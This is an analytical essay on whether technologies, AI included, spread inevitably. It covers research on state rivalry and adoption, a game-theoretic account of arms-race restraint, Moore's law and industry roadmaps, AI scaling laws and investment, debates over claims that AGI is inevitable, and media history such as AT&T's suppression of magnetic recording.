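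To test this, the two researchers assembled more than 90,000 yearly observations of how fast roughly 160 countries adopted, between 1820 and 2008, twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors. They measured adoption as the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person. They stopped counting a technology once use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after it got telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

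They measured the concentration of power with a standard index based on each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. If π is a state's average share and *n* is the number of states, the index is √[(Σπ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]. It is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything.

Adoption was faster when the index was lower. A fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average adoption rate from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, an increase of about 31 per cent. This difference was larger than the researchers found for an equivalent change in democracy, civil war or war between states. Past changes in concentration also helped to predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. Milner and Solstad caution that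 this test shows the order of the changes but cannot prove that one caused the other.

The result is less firm than the size of the dataset suggests. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the analysis in effect compares 188 years, and neighbouring years are much alike. Anything else that changed worldwide at the same time could produce a similar pattern. When Milner and Solstad added the world's average level of democracy to their global model, the estimated effect of concentration shrank by about a third but remained clear. Cause and effect also overlap somewhat, since a country that adopts new technology will usually produce more steel and use more energy. To address this, they rebuilt the index without steel and energy and got slightly larger effects.

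They also found that the link grew by about 20 per cent when they dropped televisions and cash machines, the two technologies on their list least likely to help in a conflict. We would expect this if governments are responding to danger. They found no link between the concentration of power and when people invented the twenty technologies. Twenty is a small sample, but the result suggests that rivalry between states affects what people use more than what they invent.

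Their results also fit Dafoe's point about scale. In the model of individual countries and technologies, concentration and the other predictors together accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in adoption. For the world as a whole, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent. Part of the gap arises because averaging removes noise, but even a strong global pressure evidently leaves most of the variation in how individual countries adopt particular technologies unexplained.

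Sweden's railways show how the pressure can work. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals to fund railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away, and Swedish politicians began to worry about the balance of power in Europe. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon approved the money, and by the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

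Swedes had known for years that railways could move troops, but the war made this use urgent. Milner and Solstad chose the case as an illustration, however, and Sweden would very probably have built railways eventually without the war, so the effect of competitive pressure is easiest to see in the timing.

### When both rivals would rather hold back

Competition can push people to adopt something that leaves them all worse off. Suppose two countries each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both adopt, each gets 2, because both have spent money and neither has gained an advantage. A country that adopts alone gets 4, and a country that holds back alone gets 0.

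Now suppose the technology is also dangerous, and both countries bear an expected loss of *c* if either adopts it. The table shows A's payoffs with and without that loss.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff, no shared loss | A's payoff, shared loss of *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Adopt | Hold back | 4 | 4 − *c* |
| Hold back | Adopt | 0 | −*c* |
| Adopt | Adopt | 2 | 2 − *c* |

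Without the shared loss, A should adopt no matter what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back, and if B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call adoption a dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both adopt and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people have in mind when they say competition leaves no choice.

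The shared loss can change A's best choice only if B holds back. In that case, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − *c* by adopting, so A does better to hold back when *c* is greater than 1. If B adopts, A suffers the loss anyway, and adopting still leaves A better off by 2. When *c* is greater than 1, there are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both adopt. In either case, neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

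The outcome depends on how much each country trusts the other. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is the better choice for A only if *q* is greater than 2/(*c* + 1). When *c* is 1.5, A has to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will hold back. When *c* is 3, A still has to be more than 50 per cent sure, even though both countries would end up at −1 if they both adopted and at 3 if they both held back. Two governments that fully understand the danger can therefore still adopt if neither trusts the other.

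Verification helps by giving each side grounds for a higher *q*. It also reduces the reward for cheating if inspectors can catch cheating before it brings an advantage. But it cannot help much if the two sides disagree about the danger. A government that puts *c* at 0.5 will want to adopt regardless of what its rival does. The rival is then better off adopting too, even if it puts *c* at 5.

Restraint is harder when a country has more rivals. If a country is 90 per cent sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, it can be only 59 per cent sure that all five will. Milner and Solstad similarly suggest that a few dominant states can more easily agree to restrict a technology. Their example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

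The game also assumes that the loss is the same whether one country adopts or two, but for some dangers, each adopter adds to the risk. If each adoption lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, then A gets 2 − 2*c* by joining B and −*c* by staying out, so it does better by staying out if *c* is greater than 2. Restraint is then the better choice whatever B does. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether a second developer of a dangerous technology makes an accident more likely or merely shares in an existing danger.

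### AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them

Barnett and colleagues apply the strongest form of the argument from competition to AI. They expect any nation that refuses advanced AI to fall far behind quickly. Within the economy, they expect systems that replace workers to outcompete systems that assist them, so they consider full automation inevitable.

Their example is cleaning rooms. A company could give human cleaners better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm for picking up rubbish, or it could build humanoid robots that clean rooms alone. Better equipment still requires a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no human cleaners. Barnett and colleagues think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

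The example shows that robots could remove a limit on how much cleaning gets done, but buyers also care about cost. If a cleaner with good equipment earns £15 an hour and can do three rooms an hour, each room costs £5 in wages. A robot that does one room an hour has to cost less than £5 an hour to buy, power and maintain, or the hotel will keep the cleaner. Machines tend to get cheaper, so the long-run prediction is plausible for routine cleaning. It is less plausible for work where customers want a person, as many parents do when they choose a childminder.

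Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well, but they argue that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this lets them dismiss any technology that people do restrain as not decisive. For AI, though, they have committed themselves in advance by claiming that nobody can stop full automation.

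Drago also disputes the economics, arguing that a technology with bad effects creates a "countermarket" for products that relieve them. Workers who fear replacement will pay for tools that keep them employable, and they far outnumber the companies looking to automate. More customers would mean faster feedback and lower costs as production grows, which is how solar power became competitive after years of subsidy. He thinks the effort has to begin soon, because people who have already lost their jobs can't buy much.

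Drago has a stake in this, since he co-founded a company that builds such tools, just as Barnett and colleagues have a stake in automation. The weak point in his argument is that the employer usually decides, by comparing the cost of a worker who has a good tool with the cost of an AI agent working alone. A worker's eagerness to buy the tool doesn't change that comparison unless the tool is good enough. Drago's premise that assistive tools are more useful than agents was defensible when he was writing in 2025, but it needs checking against every new generation of agents. He also admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work. Still, his argument shows that competition could favour assistance for some time in some markets, which is enough to cast doubt on the word "inevitable".

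People's ability to coordinate can also grow, though the argument for inevitability assumes it is fixed. Governments can build inspection systems, courts and treaties, and AI might help them monitor agreements. In the game, these changes would raise *q* and so could move two rivals from one stable outcome to the other without any change in the technology. This objection is valid but limited, because coordination has to improve before the rivals commit themselves, and nothing guarantees that it will.

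Coordination is also much easier in some kinds of competition than in others. One government can stop all the firms in its country from automating a particular job, so that none of them loses business to a domestic rival that automates it. No authority has that power over states. Anyone who says competition forces a company to do something should therefore specify whether the pressure comes from rivals under the same law or from rivals abroad.

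The shared loss might be large in this case. Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett and his co-founders expect redistribution and other income to keep most people prosperous even if that happens. But if they are wrong, the loss would fall mainly on workers and the companies deciding whether to automate might bear little of it, so *c* could be enormous for society and still below 1 for those companies.

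### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

The Mechanize essay presents this familiar argument as a company's choice between hastening automation and waiting for others to bring it about. The prediction that others will do so is true when other developers have the money, skill and equipment to build the same thing, want to build it, and would go ahead whatever the first company did. These conditions often hold for a profitable product that several firms are close to finishing, but are less likely to hold for an unusual idea that only one laboratory is pursuing.

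The last condition is the easiest to overlook. In the two-rival game, when *c* is above 1, each country may adopt only because it expects the other to. Each can then truthfully say that its rival would have adopted anyway, even though both would have held back if they had trusted each other. So even if every developer is right that "someone else will", the developers as a group might still have been able to avoid the outcome.

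Even where the prediction is true, it leaves open when the technology will arrive. Suppose the leading developer is eight months ahead of an equally determined rival. If the leader stops, the technology arrives about eight months later, or later still if the rival was relying on the leader's published work. Dafoe thinks the date can shift only so far. Some of the basic methods behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can try out ideas, so somebody is likely to make the breakthrough. Drago thinks individual choices can make more difference because so few people can advance the most capable systems. As evidence, he cites a researcher who reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which then had to add another $500 million.

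A delay helps only if people use it. One way to use it is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a strategy called differential technological development. Dafoe points out that engineers could have invented the seatbelt before the car, so that it would have been ready when cars began to spread. Drago similarly sees no reason why tools for attacking computers have to come before tools for defending them.

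Dafoe supports the idea but is doubtful about how often it can work. Somebody has to identify two feasible technical paths that nobody is already pursuing, and knowing even one would be enough to start a good business. They then have to predict where each path leads, including the later inventions that will build on it. These difficulties matter much less for a seatbelt, which solves a known problem with a known product, than for a plan to redirect all of AI research.

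The argument also does not settle who is responsible. A man who steals an unlocked bicycle because somebody else would have taken it by evening is still a thief. He may be right that the owner would have lost the bicycle anyway, but responsibility does not depend only on how much difference he made. Drago makes the same objection when he compares "the incentives made me do it" to "just following orders".

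People often confuse this argument with a better one, which is that the technology is coming anyway and will be safer if careful people build it first. Dafoe gives a reason of this kind for working at Google DeepMind. He believes that the character and ideas of a few decision-makers matter at critical moments, and that he can be more useful from the inside. The better argument can be valid, but showing that someone else would have built the technology is not enough. A developer also needs evidence that it is more careful than whoever would have taken its place, and that its entry does not push everyone else to go faster.

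## How forecasts and investment keep a technology on course

A company that expects its rivals to press ahead will usually press ahead too, so a shared forecast can help bring about what it predicts. The best documented example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will double at regular intervals. Engineers and managers worked for decades to keep chips on schedule, although the forecast held for so long that it can look like a property of the technology itself. Physical limits stopped some parts of the trend despite their efforts.

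### Moore's forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it about a decade. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he predicted that a single chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975.

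Moore was forecasting the design with the lowest cost per component, not the most complex one that anybody could build. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a fault more likely, and the maker has to throw faulty chips away. At any given time, therefore, each component costs least at some particular number per chip. That number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. It had been doubling roughly every year, and sixteen yearly doublings from the single transistor of 1959 give 65,536 components in 1975.

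The industry kept to that pace. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke this growth down by cause. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let engineers pack components about 32 times more densely. Together these changes accounted for a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less space. Moore thought these improvements could contribute only about another factor of four. He therefore predicted that doubling would slow to about once every two years by the end of the decade.

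Even at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip would grow by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, in forty years. Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, sold a processor with 2,300 transistors in 1971. Growth by that factor would give about 2.4 billion in 2011, and one of the server processors Intel released that year had about 2.6 billion.

### How the forecast became a timetable

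The time between generations of chips depends on when a long list of suppliers will be ready. Nothing about silicon requires it to be two years instead of three or five. A new generation needs machines that print finer patterns, light-sensitive chemicals that work with those machines, and better equipment for etching, cleaning and testing. If the printing machines are two years late, the other suppliers have spent money on equipment that nobody can use yet, so each supplier needs to know what date the others are working towards.

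In 1987, American chipmakers began to plan together through a research consortium called SEMATECH. The US Defense Department paid half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget because officials feared that the industry was losing to Japan. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how this planning grew to include a three-day workshop that Moore chaired in Texas in November 1992. About 200 people from companies, universities and government worked out what the industry would need for each generation of chips until 2007. They also set shares of the manufacturing cost, with 35 per cent for printing the patterns and 25 per cent for etching and metal wiring.

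When the planners updated this roadmap in 1994, they assumed that chips would become four times as complex every three years for another fifteen years, though many experts doubted it. The planners couldn't agree on how progress would slow, so they planned for it to continue at the same rate. A forecast that people already share has an advantage over any rival, even when confidence in it is falling, because they don't have to reach a new agreement to keep using it.

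The planners also tried to speed up development. According to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, SEMATECH set out in 1992 to cut the time between generations from three years to two. Companies identified the likely "showstoppers" and put extra research into them. The next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted a two-year interval. Adjusted for quality, microprocessor prices fell by 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm, who helped shape US policy on SEMATECH as an official, credits coordination with part of this, but notes that competition was also intensifying around the world, which gave every firm its own reason to move faster.

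Each new generation required expensive research and equipment, and people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace to improve profits. According to Flamm, no firm slowed down, because doing so risked letting a rival reach the market first. The roadmap helped firms coordinate to move faster, but they had no comparable way to agree to slow down. US law gave research consortia limited protection from antitrust action, but an agreement to delay products to raise profits would probably have been much harder to defend.

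### A partly self-fulfilling forecast

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie argues that trends like this one persist partly because technologists and others believe they will. His most detailed evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

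The shared forecast also limited what designers attempted. A faster machine would have cost more and carried a greater risk of failure, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Designers therefore aimed for the speed that everyone expected rather than the highest speed they could reach. This counts against the claim that people develop technologies to their limits, even though a graph of supercomputer speeds would seem to support it.

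MacKenzie concludes that a trend can have momentum but "never momentum of its own". He recognises that many predictions fail to fulfil themselves, and that the physical world restricts which ones can.

Nobody can rerun the history of chips without Moore's forecast, so its exact effect is unknown. It can't have been the only cause, because chipmakers beat their own roadmap by more than firms only following a timetable would have. The 1992 planners expected features of 0.10 micrometres in 2007, and by the end of that year Intel was selling chips from what it called a 0.045-micrometre process. Such names no longer matched the actual dimensions by then, but the industry was clearly ahead of the plan.

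Staying on the trend also became much harder. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chipmakers kept up the pace by adding more and more researchers, which they would not have done without customers and a strong belief that the next doubling was possible.

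### Where physics intervened

Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller components could run faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the details in 1974. The power a transistor uses to switch is roughly proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed in cycles per second.

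If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage *V* in proportion, its capacitance *C* also falls to 0.7 of its old value. The transistor can then run about 1.4 times as fast, and its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.48 of what it was. It also takes up about half the area, so the chip gets no hotter. With each generation, buyers got twice as many transistors running 40 per cent faster for the same power.

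By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage at the same rate, because transistors built for very low voltages leak too much current when off. If *V* stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses about as much power as before in half the space, so the chip produces about twice as much heat per unit of area.

Designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady and using the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. The clock speed of Intel's processors had risen nearly 240-fold, from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Intel then cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz model. Twenty years later its fastest desktop processors reached about 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. The industry had believed in faster clocks, and invested in them, about as much as it had in smaller transistors.

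Engineers did find a way around another obstacle. According to *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, it was clear by 1995 that an insulating layer inside each transistor would shrink to 0.3 nanometres within ten years, the thickness of a single layer of the material. This prospect led the American industry to join with Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan in an international roadmap in 1998. The early warning gave chipmakers time to look for a different insulator, and they eventually changed to one that worked at a greater thickness.

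The international roadmap ended with its 2016 publication. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the roadmap's editors had already begun to focus on applications because they recognised that the standard manufacturing technology would reach the limits of shrinking within about 15 years. Transistor counts kept rising after 2016, but the industry no longer had a single schedule based on making everything smaller.

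In transistor density, chipmakers came closer to the limits of their technology than almost any other manufacturers, but they considered the cost at every step. Spencer and Seidel describe a 1991 workshop at which nearly 100 specialists planned how to make a very dense memory chip by 2000, about one generation ahead of schedule. People in the industry generally thought it was possible but questioned whether it was worth the money. The 1992 roadmap also covered only mainstream silicon technology, not other materials. If the industry had organised itself around durability or security with the same determination, chips might have improved enormously in those respects too. Moore's law therefore supports the development claim for one measure, which customers would pay for and every supplier could plan around, but it does not show that people would use all the performance they bought.

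### Technological momentum

Past investment can also hold an industry to its course. Thomas Hughes, the historian who studied Britain's local power stations, called this technological momentum. An electricity network, for example, acquires power stations and cables, engineers who know how to run them, suppliers, regulations, and investors who would lose money if it changed. People can redirect a young system fairly easily, but changing it becomes more expensive as it grows and customers and governments adapt to it. Hughes placed the idea between determinism and social constructivism because society has more influence over a system at first, but the balance shifts toward the system as it ages.

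One of his cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure, and wartime demand for explosives led it to build very large plants. After the war it needed new work for its equipment and engineers, so it used them to make methanol and then, as part of the larger company IG Farben, petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than petrol from oil, but IG Farben had invested too much to give up easily. In 1933 the Nazi government agreed to guarantee it a price for the petrol. MacKenzie cites this study as evidence that people and organisations supply a technology's momentum.

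Momentum supports the retention claim, but it doesn't push people to use a technology for everything it can do, and it can prevent a better alternative from developing.

### Scaling laws and data centres

AI developers also plan around a forecast. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models' errors in predicting text shrink in a very regular way as developers increase the models' size, their training data and the computing power used to train them. The researchers' measure of error, called loss, was roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is now the computing power. Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. The formula does not measure usefulness, because a small reduction in loss can bring a large improvement in what a model can do.

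A developer can use such scaling laws to train several small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate how a much more expensive model will perform. This makes a very large investment easier to justify. A scaling law estimates what a given amount of computing power will achieve, but it doesn't predict when a developer will use that much, because somebody still has to decide to pay for it.

Between 2010 and 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew roughly four to five times a year. If chips had only doubled in performance every two years, as in Moore's law, they would have accounted for growth of about 1.4 times a year. Over five years, that is less than a sixfold increase, while growth of four times a year is more than a thousandfold. Specialised chips account for some of the difference, but developers also bought many more chips and ran them for longer. The trend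 in AI therefore depends on continued spending even more directly than Moore's law did.

Planning rules can also be wrong. The 2020 results encouraged developers to put most of their extra computing power into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind compared two of its models that had been trained with about the same computing power. One had 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The other had 70 billion but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, and they soon changed their approach.

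In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Such a plan is relatively cheap to abandon, but a signed contract for chips or electricity is harder to get out of. Once a building is finished, its owner can recover only part of the cost.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, it has to earn $3 billion a year to break even. If it earns only $1.5 billion a year, it loses money overall, but the owner will keep it open because it still earns $0.5 billion a year more than it costs to run. Past investment can therefore keep AI in use after disappointing results, but further growth requires investors to expect better returns. Because AI chips become outdated much faster than power stations, this momentum probably fades faster than an electricity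 network's.

A large commitment shows that investors expect success, but they may be mistaken. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. Many of these companies went bankrupt when traffic turned out to be growing much more slowly. Other firms later used the cables.

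Some promises about AI are also hard to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time can keep attracting money because there is no point at which it clearly fails. This argument is theoretical and fits long-range promises better than existing AI products, which customers can try and then stop paying for.

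### Claims that advanced AI is inevitable

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". In the strong version of this view the change is certain, and in the weak version it is likely. Fisher and Severini trace the strong version to writers such as Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 Vinge gave three reasons to expect a radical transformation: accelerating technical progress, machines that improve themselves, and people's desire to gain an advantage over competitors.

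The inventor Ray Kurzweil took Moore's law as a model for technology in general. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, improving quickly and then levelling off, but argued that successive technologies build on one another to produce exponential growth overall. His critic Theodore Modis replied that the overall trend may be the middle of a larger S-curve. The first part of an S-curve closely resembles exponential growth, so the record so far fits both views.

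Neither kind of curve has been reliable. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technical progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but use in the United States has reached about 92 per cent.

Fisher and Severini argue that a transformationalist has to assume that non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, that patterns in long-term history are a sound guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The strong version requires certainty about all three. They think this takes something closer to faith than to science, though they accept that weaker versions may be defensible.

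They are right about the strong version, but their list includes requirements that the weak one doesn't need to meet. AI could transform the economy by doing people's work, whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent. Progress would have to continue only until AI could do that work. Someone can expect this to take ten years without relying on a law that covers all of history.

Fisher and Severini make a better objection to how people support the weak version. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys of experts to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. People who attend these conferences are more likely than other researchers to take the idea seriously already, so the surveys may partly have measured how far the idea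 had spread among them.

Belief in inevitability can also start a race in which each rival hurries because it expects the others to, especially if the first to build AGI will gain an enormous advantage. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. This is plausible as an account of when AGI is built and how much money is spent on it, but the history of clock speeds shows that belief cannot make something technically possible.

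Some of this belief comes from the developers. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI head Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic head Dario Amodei. The essays differ greatly in length and tone, but Barkett finds the same pattern in both. The writers distance themselves from hype and then make sweeping predictions. They present AI as the next stage of human progress, mention risks without changing their conclusions, and make companies like their own seem indispensable while leaving out their commercial interests.

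The charge of treating AI as historical destiny fits Altman's essay well. He moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if that outcome had always been set. He also reduces years of disputed research and very large investments to three words, "deep learning worked". The charge fits Amodei's essay less well. Barkett relies on Amodei's statement that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That statement is more about political values than the arrival of AI, and it doesn't claim inevitability. Barkett also compares only two essays, and accepts that imitation or shared market pressures could explain part of the resemblance.

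Barkett does not claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong. An author's financial interest in a forecast is a good reason to check it, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false. Moore worked for a company that sold integrated circuits when he predicted in an electronics magazine that the circuits would soon become far cheaper, and he was right. His forecast was easy to check because he gave a number and a date, and in 1975 he also identified which cause of growth was running out. "AGI is coming" can't be checked this way until somebody defines AGI and says when to expect it.

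Talk of inevitability could raise or lower support for regulation. Barkett studied how the essays work as texts and has no evidence about their readers. MacKenzie describes people who disliked the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles because it might tempt a country to strike first. They often felt unable to oppose it because they assumed arms control agreements couldn't stop it, and their silence helped make it possible.

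Warnings about AI drew a different response in 2023. In May, prominent researchers signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, Fisher and Severini recount, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited such warnings when he proposed steps towards governing AI globally. He took the technology's power seriously but evidently thought that governments could still control it. Expecting AI to be powerful and believing that nobody can stop it may therefore have opposite effects on support for regulation. Researchers could separate these effects by giving all participants the same forecast of what AI will be able to do, telling a random half that nobody can prevent it, and asking everyone what governments should do.

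## How media industries delayed, redirected or dropped new inventions

Some of the most confident determinists have been scholars of the media. Two of the best known, Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan, taught at the University of Toronto in the mid-twentieth century. Innis, an economic historian, argued in *Empire and Communications* (1950) that the materials people write on affect how they govern. Stone and clay last for centuries but are hard to move, so they suit priesthoods and other authorities that depend on tradition, while papyrus and paper are light enough to suit governments that send orders across large territories. Innis thought a stable empire needed a balance between durable and light materials.

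In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan argued that a medium changes the scale and pace of human life whatever people use it to communicate, which is what he meant by "the medium is the message". He also claimed that a medium pushed to its limit reverses its effects. For example, cars let people travel faster until so many people drive that traffic slows everyone down.

McLuhan's idea of reversal implies that people who use a medium for everything it can do will lose what they wanted from it, but not that they will use it that much. Drivers tired of traffic can take a train, and a city can charge them to enter the centre. McLuhan also gave no way to tell in advance where a medium's limit is, so almost any unwelcome effect could be called a reversal.

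The media historian Brian Winston thought McLuhan was careless about cause and effect. In *How Does Technological Development And Adoption Occur In The Media?*, Winston (2006) quotes McLuhan's claim that the printed book brought in nationalism, industrialism and universal literacy, and objects that these appeared centuries after Gutenberg. Printers in Korea and China had also used movable type before Gutenberg, without the same results.

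### Who wanted television

The Welsh critic Raymond Williams argued in *The Technology and the Society* (1974) that people had looked for television "with certain purposes and practices already in mind". He thought determinists should ask why anybody had wanted a medium in the first place. He criticised the view that television emerged from research and then changed society, and also the view that society was changing anyway and merely put television to use. He thought people who held either view treated research as something that runs by itself.

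Williams's evidence is the order of events. Inventors defined television as a technical goal between about 1875 and 1890, decades before anyone had the parts for a good system. Paul Nipkow devised a method of scanning images in 1884. Williams grants that the lack of suitable valves and amplifiers caused some of the delay, but he also blames a lack of money. Armies and trading companies paid for the telegraph and the telephone because they already needed to send messages, but no comparable organisation needed to send moving pictures to the public. Work on television sped up in the 1920s, when radio broadcasting offered a model to copy.

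By then many families lived far from their relatives and spent more of their money on their own homes, a way of life that Williams called "mobile privatisation". They wanted news of the distant employers and governments they depended on. Williams described even colour sets as no better than "a very inferior kind of cinema", but people preferred television because it brought news, sport and entertainment into the home. Picture quality was the obvious thing for engineers to push to its limit, but it did not decide which medium won.

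Part of Williams's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that television served existing needs. Manufacturers invested in transmitters and receivers before they knew what to broadcast, and then filled the time with coronations, sporting events and plays. They wanted to sell household machines, and many viewers may have felt a need for television only after they bought a set. Williams partly allows for this when he says that a need attracts money and official permission sooner if it matches the priorities of "the real decision-making groups". His theory therefore explains whose purposes count better than it shows what the public wanted.

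### Winston's model

Winston turned this kind of history into a general model of media technology since the Industrial Revolution. He advised against applying it to other fields without more research, and suspected that medicine and weapons might be different because the push there is stronger and the resistance weaker. Fuchs thought technical experts had the most control over demand in those same two fields.

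The model begins with scientific competence, the general knowledge that an invention draws on. Someone then has an idea for using that knowledge, and someone, often a different person, builds prototypes. The electric telegraph went through these stages slowly. According to Williams, someone proposed one as early as 1753, and the Admiralty turned down an English inventor who approached it in 1816.

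Winston sorts prototypes into four kinds:

- A partial prototype works badly or not at all.
- A parallel prototype works but serves another purpose, like the laboratory equipment for demonstrating electromagnetic waves that engineers later adapted for radio.
- A rejected prototype could do the job, but nobody takes it up. The early telegraphs belong here.
- An accepted prototype spreads to some extent and can hold back something better. Winston's example is the punched-card calculator, which was so common that it distorted research on electronic computers.

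The next stage is what he calls a supervening social necessity, a need from outside the laboratory that leads people to adopt one of the prototypes. For the telegraph, this was the railways' need for fast signals, and engineers had a working system from 1837. The need can come from another technology, as it did here, from companies that want something new to sell, or from a wider social change. For example, the rise of the large business corporation created the modern office and demand for telephones, typewriters and calculators. People call the device they adopt at this point the "invention", even if an earlier one worked just as well.

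Winston therefore interprets multiple discovery differently from the determinists. Bell and Gray filed their telephone designs at the patent office on the same day, but the science they used was not new, so he thinks it cannot explain why both were working on the problem in the 1870s. Winston makes the same argument about photography in *Let Them Eat Laptops* (2007). Thomas Wedgwood described its basic principles in 1802, about half a century after investigators recorded how sunlight affects silver compounds. Winston attributes the new interest to a growing middle class that wanted cheap portraits, book illustrations and pictures for its walls.

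Existing institutions then limit how much the invention can disrupt them. Winston calls this the "law" of the suppression of radical potential, and puts "law" in quotation marks because the result varies from case to case. David Staley (1999), reviewing Winston's book *Media Technology and Society*, gives patents and institutional inertia as typical means of suppression. Winston regards suppression as necessary for a new medium to spread, since the medium spreads at a pace and in a form that established companies can usually survive. He says a medium shaped this much is "bound to be adopted to one degree or another". He accepts that this is also a kind of determinism, in which society takes the role usually given to technology.

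### Magnetic recording

In early 1935, the engineer Clarence Hickman had a machine about six feet tall in his office at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. It answered his telephone when he was out and recorded callers on magnetic tape. According to Communications of the ACM, AT&T soon ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic tape. Hardly anyone outside the company knew about the work until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the archives in the 1990s.

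Clark also found memos that gave the company's reasons. Managers believed that people would use the telephone much less if their calls could be recorded. They also thought businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract. The company estimated that about two-thirds of calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious, and it expected those callers to stop using the telephone. They did not, but AT&T could not have known that without allowing calls to be recorded.

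The order to stop may have been less complete than it sounds. Clark, quoted by Gizmodo, says that AT&T refused to develop magnetic recording for consumers and discouraged others from developing or using it. AT&T's control of the telephone network probably mattered as much as its control of Hickman. From the early 1920s, American firms could buy phonograph-based answering machines, but AT&T's opposition confined the machines to large companies' private telephone systems.

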